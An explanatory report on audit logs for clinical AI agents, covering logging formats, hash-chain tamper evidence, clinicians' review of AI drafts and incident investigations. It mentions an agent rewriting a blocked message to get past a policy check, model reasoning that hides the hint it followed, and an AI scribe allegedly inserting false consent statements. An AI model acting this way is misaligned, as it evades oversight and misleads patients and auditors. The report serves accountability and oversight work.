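The main argument for keeping every record is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. In New York, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, although the model had predicted 31.7%. The developers found this in 2,122 records, 0.07% of the total. A random 1% sample would have contained about 21 of them, too few for a firm conclusion. Keeping only the riskier calls favours cases that someone already considered unusual. Gradual changes, such as clinicians checking less, would mostly happen in the routine calls that the hospital discarded.

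Sampling is worse still for investigating a single case. Suppose Dr Osei's hospital keeps a random 10% of model calls. If the software selects each call separately, the hospital will have all three calls for only one refill in a thousand. If it selects whole runs, the hospital will have all three for one refill in ten and no record of the other nine. A sensible compromise would be to keep the header, model, user, target and references for every call, and to sample only the bulky material, such as artifacts and full prompts. If an agent drafts orders, the hospital should probably keep the full text as well, at least for a while.

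Privacy is a reason to keep less text in a MedLog record. The record can contain patient data and traces of how a clinician works, so it needs encryption, restricted access and its own audit log. AI companies also worry that a large collection of inputs and outputs could help someone imitate a model or reconstruct its secret instructions.

References reduce these risks, and Bern stored them as pointers to cells in its database. As with Stanford's session log, though, the data may have changed since the model read them. *ClinGuard* (2026), a later design for recording clinical AI decisions, includes both pointers to FHIR data and a hash, a short code computed from the context. An auditor could detect a change by recomputing the hash, but the hospital would still need to keep old versions of the data to show what the model saw.

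Logging can also slow care. The developers recommend writing records in the background so that a slow log never delays an alert or a model's answer. Where the network is unreliable, a device can store records and send them later. Prioritizing patient care in these ways seems right, but a model call can then succeed while its record gets lost.

### Why MedLog stays outside the medical record

The developers want MedLog to be separate from the legal medical record, the official account of a patient's care. AI outputs that influence care would stay in the EHR, and MedLog would contain only pointers to them. The aim is to limit exposure of sensitive material and to keep MedLog out of the designated record set, HIPAA's term for the records patients have a right to inspect and copy. Dr Osei's patient could then obtain the signed order but would have no automatic right to the records of the three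 model calls.

A hospital can't achieve this just by storing the log on another server. HIPAA's definition of a designated record set includes any records that a provider uses to make decisions about individuals. If Dr Osei consulted a model's answer that existed only in MedLog, the hospital would have trouble arguing that the answer was outside the set. Storing the log separately also wouldn't, by itself, protect it from a demand in a lawsuit.

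The developers also propose including MedLog records in the files that patients can download through Blue Button, an American scheme for sharing health data. Hospitals could do this even with a separate log, because they may give patients more than HIPAA requires, but patients' access would then depend on the hospital's willingness to share the records.

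## The Auditable Agents framework and tamper-evident logs

A common format such as MedLog specifies what developers should record about each model call. A hospital also needs to judge whether its logs, taken together, are enough to settle a dispute about what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this, based on five things an auditor must be able to establish.

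The Auditable Agents framework distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of examining that evidence. A hospital can have the evidence and never examine it, as the Memorial Healthcare System case shows.

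The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Without logs, a hospital wouldn't know what to fix, and Dr Osei couldn't answer an accusation. Those problems would remain even if the hospital accepted responsibility for whatever its agents do, though that might satisfy an injured patient.

### A verdict in five parts

In this framework, an audit ends in a verdict V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The letters stand for the action under audit, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from changes. Each part depends on a property of the records, which the paper calls a dimension and measures in one or more ways. The table applies the main measures to Dr Osei's refill, using only the EHR's audit log:

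| Part of the verdict | Dimension and main measures | Result for the refill |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability: share of relevant actions recorded; share of the necessary fields kept for each | 4/5; 3/4 |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage: share of the task's phases that are visible; amount of activity in the missing phases | The request for approval is missing, as any retries would be |
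| Compliance | Policy checkability: share of rules that the log can decide | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution: share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever set the task | 0/5 |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digital signatures) | Depends on the EHR |

The agent took five relevant actions: three reads, a draft order and a request for approval. The signature isn't counted because nobody knows whether it was the agent's. The EHR's log contains the reads and the draft but not the request, so action coverage is 4/5. If reconstructing an action takes four fields (say the time, patient, item and content), the log has 3/4 of them because it lacks the content. The paper measures these separately because a log could have perfect action coverage while recording only that the agent used a tool.

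The chain behind each action runs from Dr Osei to the agent to the tool that fetched or saved the data. The log records Dr Osei's name but not the agent or the tool. Since the recorded chain is incomplete for all five actions, attribution completeness is 0/5.

Context matters because an agent can arrive at the same final action in different ways. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

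Calculating 4/5 requires knowing that there were five actions. That total is given in the invented case, but an investigator with only the EHR's log wouldn't know that a request was missing from it. These measures are therefore more useful before launch, when a hospital can give the agent a scripted task with a fictitious patient and count the actions missing from the logs.

Combining a hospital's logs can improve the scores, because the framework counts a field as recorded if any entry about the action contains it. An agent trace could supply the missing request and the names of the agent and its tools, once someone has matched the trace's entries to the EHR's.

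A system counts as auditable when seven of the measures meet thresholds chosen for that system. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so a hospital could call almost any agent auditable by setting them low.

### Rules that a log cannot decide

Suppose the hospital requires a clinician to approve every refill. A program that checks the log against this rule can return one of three results: complied, violated or undecidable. It can return one of the first two only if the log shows whether a clinician made the signature at 9:14:19. If the agent can sign with Dr Osei's login, the entry would be the same whether the agent or Dr Osei signed, and the result is undecidable.

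The paper generalises this in a proposition. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and let L be the record. If some field in F is missing from L for every step that could help decide the rule, then the rule's result is ⊥ (undecidable), because a decision requires every field in F. However many refills the hospital logs this way, it can't prove that a clinician approved any of them.

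"Auditable Agents" acknowledges that this is not a deep result. It is also slightly too strong, because if an order reached the pharmacy with no signature, the log would reveal a violation even though it can't distinguish Dr Osei from the agent. The missing field stops the hospital from proving compliance, but the hospital can still catch some breaches.

Other rules depend on different log fields. "Someone must open a kidney test before drafting a metformin order" is decidable because the EHR's log contains the item opened and the times. Like the approval rule, "Patient data may go only to approved models" is undecidable, in this case because the log contains no model calls.

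A program can check the approval rule mechanically if the agent has its own login and no way to sign. The framework covers only rules that can be checked this way, such as a rule requiring a clinician's signature. The paper leaves open the problem of checking whether the clinician properly considered the dose.

### How a hash chain works

The integrity scale has four levels. At level 0, someone can change entries without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

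A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. The usual method, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters. In this example, the codes are invented and cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Code of the previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:14:05, agent opens kidney test | none | 7d86 |
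| 2 | 9:14:15, agent saves draft, metformin 500 mg | 7d86 | b3f1 |
| 3 | 9:14:19, Osei signs order | b3f1 | 52ac |

The software builds the chain as it writes the log:

1. It writes entry 1 and computes the code 7d86 from it.
2. It copies 7d86 into entry 2, then computes b3f1 from the whole of entry 2, including the copied code.
3. It copies b3f1 into entry 3 and computes 52ac in the same way.

Suppose someone changes the dose in entry 2 to 1,000 mg. An auditor who recomputes the code of entry 2 gets, say, e90a. Entry 3 still contains the original code, b3f1, so the auditor knows someone has altered the log.

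An intruder with full access to the log could make the chain consistent again by copying e90a into entry 3 and recomputing every later code. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the original last code, 52ac, stored somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

Digital signatures make such rewriting harder. The logging software uses a private key to compute a signature for each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. The intruder would need the private key to sign the altered entries again.

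Whoever holds the signing key can still rewrite the log. If the agent's vendor holds it, the signatures offer little protection in a dispute with that vendor. The signatures also don't identify the person who used the key, so they can't establish whether Dr Osei clicked the button.

Entries at the end of a chain need extra protection. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a short test in which a signed chain revealed altered entries and forged signatures, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Deleting entry 3 from the refill's log would remove the signature and leave two entries that still match. The hospital can guard against this by regularly giving the latest code and the number of entries to someone outside the team that runs the log.

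A hash chain preserves false entries just as well as true ones and, like any tamper-evident log, can't reveal actions that the software never logged. *Mandato* (2026), another design for logging agents' actions, includes a plan to test for missing entries by deliberately causing failures and comparing the log with calls observed elsewhere. The target is no missing entries, but there are no results yet.

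### Evidence from a scan, a firewall and missing logs

*Auditable Agents* supports its framework with evidence from three tools, all built by members of the same research group. It does not include a complete audit of a deployed system.

Agent Audit is a tool that scans an agent's code before deployment. In six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. "Auditable Agents" argues that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure what the projects log.

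The count may also include many false alarms. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

Aegis, the second tool, is a firewall that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it happens. It allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. The median delay over 1,000 consecutive interceptions was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, intercepting the refill's five actions would add about 40 milliseconds to a task that takes more than ten seconds.

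False alarms would probably be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool uses. If a hospital had the same error rate and the errors were independent, about 6% of refills with five actions would trigger at least one false alarm. Aegis also records the immediate executor of an action more fully than the chain of people and agents behind it, so it would only partly fix the refill's attribution problem.

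The third tool is for cases where the logs are lost. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with the list of keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. After the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, the method identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the hidden signal. With the names left in, the figure was only 33% to 54%, so the task is difficult even with good records.

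The method works only if the agents' developers build in the signal beforehand, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens it. It would do little for the refill, because opening a lab result produces no text to analyse and a draft order is probably too short to carry a reliable signal. A hospital therefore can't count on this method to recover what it failed to log.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

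*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a detailed log format that uses hash chains and signatures. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, although it describes its format as standard. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, published it in March 2026 and revised it in August, and the revision expires in February 2027.

The draft requires twelve fields in every record, including the agent's ID and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. When the agent uses a tool, the record also includes the tool's name. None of the required fields identifies the person who set the task. People appear mainly when the agent refers a decision to them or when they override it. The EHR's log has almost the opposite gap, because it records Dr Osei but not the agent or the tool. The draft alone would still leave the refill's attribution completeness at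 0/5.

The main change in August was to require each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The March version let developers log everything after the event, and such a log can't prove that any check took place before the agent acted. Under the revision, if the agent decides to refuse an action or refer it to a person, the software must write the record first.

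For high-risk systems on the AI Act's Annex III list, the revision also requires a record before any change to outside data, such as saving a draft order. Dr Osei's agent would more likely be high-risk as a medical device, so it is unclear whether this stricter rule would apply. The draft still gives August 2026 as the start of the Act's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them.

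A record's timestamp is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. The revision therefore recommends timestamps from an outside authority for systems with stronger identity checks. It also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit anything, but a hospital that runs both the agent and the gateway may have one if a patient is suing it. Giving a compliance team or outside auditor control of a second, append-only copy, as the draft suggests, would help more.

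To protect privacy, the draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs and requires hashes instead. As with ClinGuard's hashes, the hospital would still need its own copy of the data to show what the model received. Hashes also provide less privacy than the draft suggests, because someone who knows the format of a short entry, such as a lab value, can hash every plausible value until one matches the logged hash.

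### Recording who approved the agent

An investigator may also need to know how the refill agent came to be running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of the decisions and changes made over a model's lifetime, from training to daily use. The log covers events such as a new model version or a changed prompt. It also includes approvals, exceptions to normal controls and formal statements of compliance, and records who made each decision, why, and what it applied to.

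One of their hypothetical cases resembles the refill example. A health system uses an assistant called NoteAssist to draft visit notes and follow-up plans. Months later, the patient safety office finds a group of patients whose follow-up for abnormal test results came late, and many of their doctors had used the assistant. The investigators need to know which version was active, whether someone had changed its templates and who had approved its wider use. In many organisations this information is scattered across vendor documents, EHR settings and emails.

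For the refill, such a log could show that a committee had approved the agent only for drafting and that someone later gave it permission to sign. It would probably not show that the agent opened the kidney test of Dr Osei's patient. Nian and colleagues point out that the proposal covers a model's lifecycle but leaves out most of what an agent does in a single task, such as tool uses, retries and hand-overs. A hospital would want records of both.

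Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version with a hash chain, mainly to show that developers can add it with little code. They write that an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has shortened the log. The ATI test suggests this is only partly true, because a chain that has lost its last entries still passes.

"Auditable Agents" cautions that the log gives the order of events but doesn't establish that one caused another. If delays in follow-up began a week after someone changed NoteAssist's template, the change would be a likely cause, but the hospital would still have to read the charts to confirm it.

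### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and an agent trace can record it. For the refill, the trace might read, "Kidney function is normal, so the current dose is appropriate." This looks like the explanation that the other logs lack.

Research from 2025 and 2026, including work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has found that such text does not always faithfully describe how a model reached its answer. In one common test, researchers put a hint in the question, and models often follow the hint but give reasons that don't mention it. The refill agent could similarly have copied the dose from the last prescription, then written a sentence about kidney function because notes on metformin usually contain one.

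The Agent Audit Trail draft has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning. The hash can show that the text the hospital later produces is the text the agent wrote at the time, but not that the text was an accurate explanation. The draft also has optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. If those values come from the model, the log can't show that they are accurate either.

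Written reasoning is still useful as a lead, because an investigator can check parts of it against other records. For example, the reasoning may mention a normal kidney result. If the gateway's log shows that no result reached the model, the statement had no basis. If the log shows that a normal result did, the reasoning is consistent with the evidence, though the model may have ignored the result.

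A stronger test is to repeat the model call, replacing the normal kidney result with one so low that doctors would usually stop metformin, and see whether the draft changes. If the model proposes the same dose every time, it probably wasn't using the result. The test requires the full input, the same model version and settings, and several runs, because a model's answers can vary. It would show how the model tends to behave, but wouldn't prove what happened at 9:14. If a hospital can keep only the full input or the model's reasoning, it should keep the input.

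## What logs show about clinicians' review of AI drafts

When Dr Osei signs the metformin order, the EHR records that someone using Dr Osei's login accepted it. A patient or regulator usually also wants to know whether the doctor read the draft and checked it against the chart. Texas law requires review for some uses of AI, and many hospitals treat it as their main protection against a model's mistakes. A log may contain indirect evidence of review, such as how long the draft was open, what the clinician changed and which records the clinician opened before signing, but it can't record what the clinician noticed.

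### Doctors who missed errors in AI drafts

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues shows how easily a doctor can approve a faulty draft. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it.

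Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits.

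Together, these figures mean that for each faulty draft, at least four doctors changed the wording but left the error in. A hospital that measured review by edits would have counted those doctors as careful.

Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts are too few to give a reliable error rate for a real clinic. The patients were also fictitious. Dr Osei would know many of the people who write in, but would also have others in the waiting room. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how often they would have made similar mistakes without them. The study is still good evidence that a doctor can approve a draft, even after editing it, without catching a dangerous mistake.

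Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, the remaining errors will become harder to catch as models improve. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4's replies to teenagers and their parents, in which the model disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases. At that rate, a doctor could approve a hundred good drafts before seeing one with such a disclosure.

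*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that AI scribes, which draft visit notes from recorded consultations, also make mistakes that can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

### What time, edits and chart views can show

An investigator without a set of known errors has to rely on traces of the clinician's behaviour:

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
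|---|---|---|
| Time from draft to signature | The most time the clinician can have spent on the finished draft | The clinician may have been doing something else |
| Edits | The clinician worked on at least part of the text | A good draft needs no edits, and an edited one can still contain an error |
| Records opened before signing | The relevant result was on the screen | An agent may have opened it under the clinician's login |
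| Corrections after signing | Someone noticed an error later | An error that nobody notices leaves no correction |

Average reply times are weak evidence of how carefully clinicians checked AI drafts. Researchers at NYU found that the drafts cut reply time by about 7%, or 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. That implies a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft and only slightly less with one. The average doesn't show how much of that time doctors spent reading the patient's message, searching the chart or correcting the draft.

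More editing doesn't necessarily mean more careful review either. A doctor who rewrites half of each message may just have a worse drafting tool than a colleague who changes one word. A 2026 Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, described in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, found that drafts may add editing work in some cases.

A hospital has to keep both the original draft and the signed version to measure edits, because readers can't reliably work out the AI's part from the final text. In another study in the systematic review, health professionals correctly identified 73% of the messages written by GPT-3.5 but only 50% of those written by doctors. The review also mentions a study in which clinicians' decisions to use AI drafts correlated strongly with quantitative metrics. Software may therefore be fairly good at detecting whether a doctor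 used a draft, but not necessarily whether the doctor checked it.

Huilgol and colleagues call time-and-motion studies, in which an observer records what clinicians do and for how long, the gold standard for validating audit logs. They cite studies that used this method but give no figures for how closely the logs matched the observers' records. A figure from one hospital might not apply to another, because EHR features differ between sites.

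Even perfect agreement between the log and an observer would validate only the log's record of time and activity. An observer standing behind Dr Osei could confirm that the kidney result was on the screen for 12 seconds, but not whether Dr Osei compared it with the dose. Biro and colleagues knew which drafts were wrong, so they could test for that kind of checking.

### Reconstructing what a doctor saw and did

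Logs can also be hard to interpret. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what doctors did after opening 799 alerts about older patients who had just left hospital. The alerts went to 75 primary care doctors at a Massachusetts medical group that used Epic. They warned of drug risks, and some recommended a test or a change of medication. Each alert stayed in the doctor's inbox until someone opened it, much as an AI draft might wait for approval.

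The researchers had no clear documentation for many of the log's codes. To decipher these codes, they created simulated patients and triggered alerts for them. A doctor then opened the alerts and moved around the charts while a data manager looked for the matching log entries.

Reconstructing a past inbox took more work because the log didn't keep earlier versions of lists that change. The researchers collected every message sent to a doctor in the year before an alert, then removed those the doctor had dealt with or postponed by that date. Amroze and colleagues note that medication lists have the same problem. In the refill case, an entry would show that someone opened the medication list at 9:14:05, but an investigator might have to work out which drugs were on it from earlier and later changes.

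The log had usable data on 616 alerts that the intended doctor opened. After 208 of these (34%), the doctor looked at the patient's chart within five minutes. The other 408 stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Doctors may have opened some alerts between appointments and returned to them later, so the short viewing times may not indicate neglect. By the end of the following day, doctors had done something in the patient's chart after 538 of all 799 alerts.

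The longer window also counts chart activity that the alert didn't prompt. For 172 alerts, someone other than the intended doctor opened the message first. The intended doctor did something in the chart by the next day in 58% of these cases, compared with 70% when the doctor had opened the alert. A colleague may have passed the warning on, but doctors also have other reasons to open the chart of a patient who has just left hospital.

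Medication-related actions separated the two groups better. Doctors viewed the medication list or ordered a drug after 22% of the alerts they had opened themselves, compared with 10% of the others. An investigator looking for signs of a check should therefore search for the particular record that the check required, because general activity in the chart is weak evidence.

### Four seconds before a signature

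If the signature on the refill was Dr Osei's own, Dr Osei spent at most four seconds on the finished draft. That is enough time to read 16 words at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. Dr Osei could have read "metformin 500 mg, twice daily with meals", but could hardly have opened the kidney result and compared it with the dose. Four seconds would also be too short to read a 400-word visit note properly.

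The four-second interval is therefore strong evidence against a careful check between the draft and the signature, but much weaker evidence against an earlier check, because four seconds is enough to see that a draft matches a decision already made. An investigator should search log entries from well before 9:14, perhaps as far back as the patient's last visit. If there is no sign of an earlier check, it becomes less likely that one happened, but Dr Osei might have remembered the result or heard it from a colleague.

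Delegated identity makes this search harder because the agent's reads also appear under Dr Osei's name. If the hospital's software counted an order as reviewed whenever the signer's login had opened the relevant result before signing, it would count this refill and every other refill for which the agent fetched the result, even if Dr Osei never looked at any of the results. The hospital has to exclude the agent's reads before it can measure the doctor's.

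A longer interval would allow more time for a check but wouldn't show that one took place. If the signature had come at 9:34, Dr Osei might have spent 20 minutes with another patient before signing. Signing in batches can hide a check that did take place. Dr Osei could read ten drafts carefully and then sign them all with one click, giving all ten signatures the same time. Logging when each draft appeared on the screen would help an investigator distinguish this from ten unread approvals.

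### The consent statement at Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Sharp had started using Abridge, an AI scribe, in April 2025. The disputed sentence is about something the clinician supposedly said. De Marco (2025) sets out the allegations in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*.

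Saucedo says he discovered from his notes that a Sharp clinic had recorded his appointment in July. The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even where this had not happened. California law prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo contacted it. The lawsuit estimates the rollout may have affected more than 100,000 patients, and it seeks damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent.

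These are allegations, including the account of the apology. Sharp told ArcaMax it could not comment on pending litigation. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. No court appears to have found that the consent statement was false or that Abridge's software wrote it.

A court would need evidence of whether anyone asked Saucedo for consent and how the sentence got into his note. The recording could show whether anyone asked, but it may have been deleted before he sued, four months after the appointment. The clinic allegedly told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports a further allegation that Abridge keeps recordings to improve its AI. If that is true, a copy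 might survive.

Even a complete recording could omit valid consent, because a clinician who follows the law asks for permission before starting to record. EMARKETER notes that Abridge supplies scripts for making the request, but a script doesn't show that anyone read it aloud. A form signed at check-in would be better evidence, as would a time-stamped entry in the app, provided that a person had to make the entry.

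The origin of the sentence should be easier to establish. If Sharp or Abridge kept the original draft, a lawyer could compare it with the signed note and with the template in use that day. The EHR's log might show whether the clinician edited the note before signing. The sentence would not be evidence that Saucedo consented if the software added it to every note regardless of what was said. If the clinician typed it, the court would have a contemporaneous statement from someone in the room.

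A sentence stating that the clinician asked the patient for permission could also be useful evidence about the clinician's review. Clinicians need the chart to check a dose, but they should already know whether they asked for permission. If the statement was false and already in the draft, whoever signed the note either overlooked it or let it stand. That would be better evidence about the review than the time between the draft and the signature.

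Patients elsewhere have also sued over Abridge. EMARKETER describes a case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in California. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one in Pennsylvania, and *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) covers another against Dayton Children's Hospital. These reports focus on the recording of patients and the vendor's use of the audio, not on false consent statements.

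A patient may not be able to check such a statement by requesting the audio. In August 2026, a Washington state trial court ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a clinic could withhold the recording of a telehealth visit because it served an "administrative purpose". The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, had filed a brief supporting the clinic. The brief argued that only the doctor's final note reflects professional judgement, according to Henry's AMA article *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. This argument depends heavily on the doctor having reviewed the draft, but the recording is one of the few things anyone could use to check that review.

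### Whether hospitals should log review more closely

Besides the clinician's signature, a hospital's EHR could log when a draft appeared, whether the clinician scrolled to the end, how long each part was visible and which sources the clinician opened. Managers could then notice if clinicians checked drafts less as they got used to a tool, and a clinician accused of carelessness might be able to prove otherwise.

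One objection to more detailed logs is that they put staff under surveillance. Huilgol and colleagues describe studies that have already used existing logs to measure doctors' work at weekends and after hours, to compare women with men and to predict users' roles from their behaviour. With more detailed logs, a manager could rank doctors by the seconds they spend on each draft. This would be intrusive, and also unfair, because a doctor who signs quickly may know the patients well. Some staff might also switch to a chatbot on their own phones to avoid the monitoring.

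Another objection is that clinicians would start clicking only to create a record of review. If the hospital required a draft to stay open for 30 seconds, a doctor could open it, look away and sign when the time was up. If it required the doctor to open the kidney result, the doctor could open it and close it without reading it. The log would then contain evidence of checks that never happened, and an investigator would learn less from it than from a log showing that the doctor signed after four seconds. A 30-second wait could also add more time than the 20 seconds that drafts saved at NYU.

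Hospitals can address much of the objection about surveillance by restricting access to the logs. They could report review times only for whole departments, and examine one person's entries only when investigating an incident. Even with these limits, staff have an incentive to click for show as long as the hospital judges them by their clicks.

A better measure than review time is the share of errors that review catches. The hospital could keep each draft alongside its signed version and have independent clinicians compare a random sample with the charts. Suppose they find significant errors in 40 of 500 drafts, and the original clinicians had corrected 10 of those 40 before signing. Review would have caught the errors in 25% of the faulty drafts. The comparison takes expensive staff time and would include too few errors to judge individual clinicians, but the hospital would learn how far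 it can rely on sign-offs.

Some extra logging is still worthwhile, especially of when a draft appears and which results are displayed with it. For example, a good approval screen might show Dr Osei the latest kidney result next to the proposed dose. Dr Osei would then not need to open the result separately, so the log would lack the usual entry showing that it was opened. The hospital should still choose that screen because it makes checking easier, and should ask the EHR company to log what the screen displays.

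## Two incident investigations, in Ontario and Australia

In September 2024, an AI note-taker recorded doctors discussing patients in a meeting at an Ontario hospital. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent retrieved non-public files from an Australian government website for health statistics. Although neither incident involved an agent changing an EHR, the published accounts of both investigations show which records the investigators could use and which they lacked.

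### The note-taker at the Ontario hospital

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) is a letter to the unnamed hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, whose office oversees the province's health privacy law. The hospital itself reported most of the facts in the letter.

A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of its hepatology rounds, a video meeting about patients with liver disease, did not remove him from the invitation. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, so the invitation stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, on his own device. On 23 September, the tool used the meeting link in his calendar to join the rounds and recorded them without notice. The transcript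 contained the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven inpatients.

Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician did not attend the rounds after he left, but "his AI agent did". The commissioner's letter describes Otter.ai only as a transcription tool, and nothing in it suggests that a language model decided which meetings to join. Whether the software was an agent matters little for attribution, because either way it attended on the invitation of someone who wasn't there.

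The hospital found out about the recording because Otter.ai automatically emailed the people on the invitation a summary with access to the full transcript. Scassa presumes that at least one of them reported it. If the tool had sent the summary only to the account holder, the hospital might never have found out.

### Records of the Ontario breach

The letter mentions no log from the EHR, the meeting software or Otter.ai. More ordinary records were enough to establish most of the sequence:

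| What happened | Record that shows it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recorded the rounds | The emailed summary and the transcript | Whether Otter.ai still has a copy |
| It joined through the physician's calendar | The invitation, which still included him | Whether it joined other meetings |
| It captured data on seven patients | The transcript | Who read it |
| The email had 65 intended recipients | The recipient list | Who opened it |
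| 53 of them deleted it or never received it | Their replies to the hospital | What happened to the copies of the other 12, who had apparently left the hospital |

An EHR audit log would not have shown the breach, because the patients' data left the hospital as speech. If a doctor opened a chart during the meeting to read out a result, the log would contain an ordinary entry by an authorized user. A privacy officer could have checked every entry for the seven patients that day and found nothing wrong. The only trace in an EHR that the letter mentions is a notice of the breach, which the hospital later put in the record of a patient who had died and had no known estate trustee.

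An EHR's log is much more useful when someone misuses the EHR itself. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a physician who searched several hospitals' shared EHR for newborn boys and then offered their parents circumcisions at his private practice. Mondaq's *PHIPA Decision 298 first imposition of administrative monetary penalties* reports 146 searches in three weeks. Even in that case, the hospital seems to have learned of the problem from two parents' complaints.

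The least certain statement in the Otter.ai letter is that, to the best of the hospital's knowledge, the tool used no other hospital invitation in the physician's calendar. The hospital could check which of its invitations still included him, but it would need the meeting software's attendance records or his Otter.ai account history to find out whether the tool had joined any of those meetings. The hospital had also left contact with Otter.ai to the physician, telling him to ask the company to delete the recording, but he did not respond.

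### What the commissioner recommended

The commissioner's office made eight recommendations and asked for an update by 27 January 2026. The hospital should:

- ask Otter.ai directly to delete the patients' data
- remove the email from the accounts of the 12 recipients who had left, and follow up with any who received it at an outside address
- change its breach protocol so that the privacy office immediately makes such deletion requests itself
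- tell staff more clearly to use only hospital-approved devices for work
- audit how it ends people's access when they leave, including access to calendar invitations
- require a virtual lobby for meetings about patients, where the host must approve each participant
- check its governance of AI scribes against the commissioner's guidance
- mention in its policies and training that a privacy breach can lead to administrative fines

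None of these measures requires a new log. The lobby would probably have helped most, because a host would have had to admit the tool before it could record. The hospital's firewall fix, which blocks AI scribes for people on site, probably wouldn't have stopped a tool running on a former employee's account. Unapproved AI is also common in US health care, so hospitals there have reason to check their invitation lists.

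Asking a vendor to delete a recording protects patients but can destroy evidence. Before Otter.ai deletes anything, an investigator would want the company to list the hospital meetings the account had joined and everyone who had opened the transcript.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

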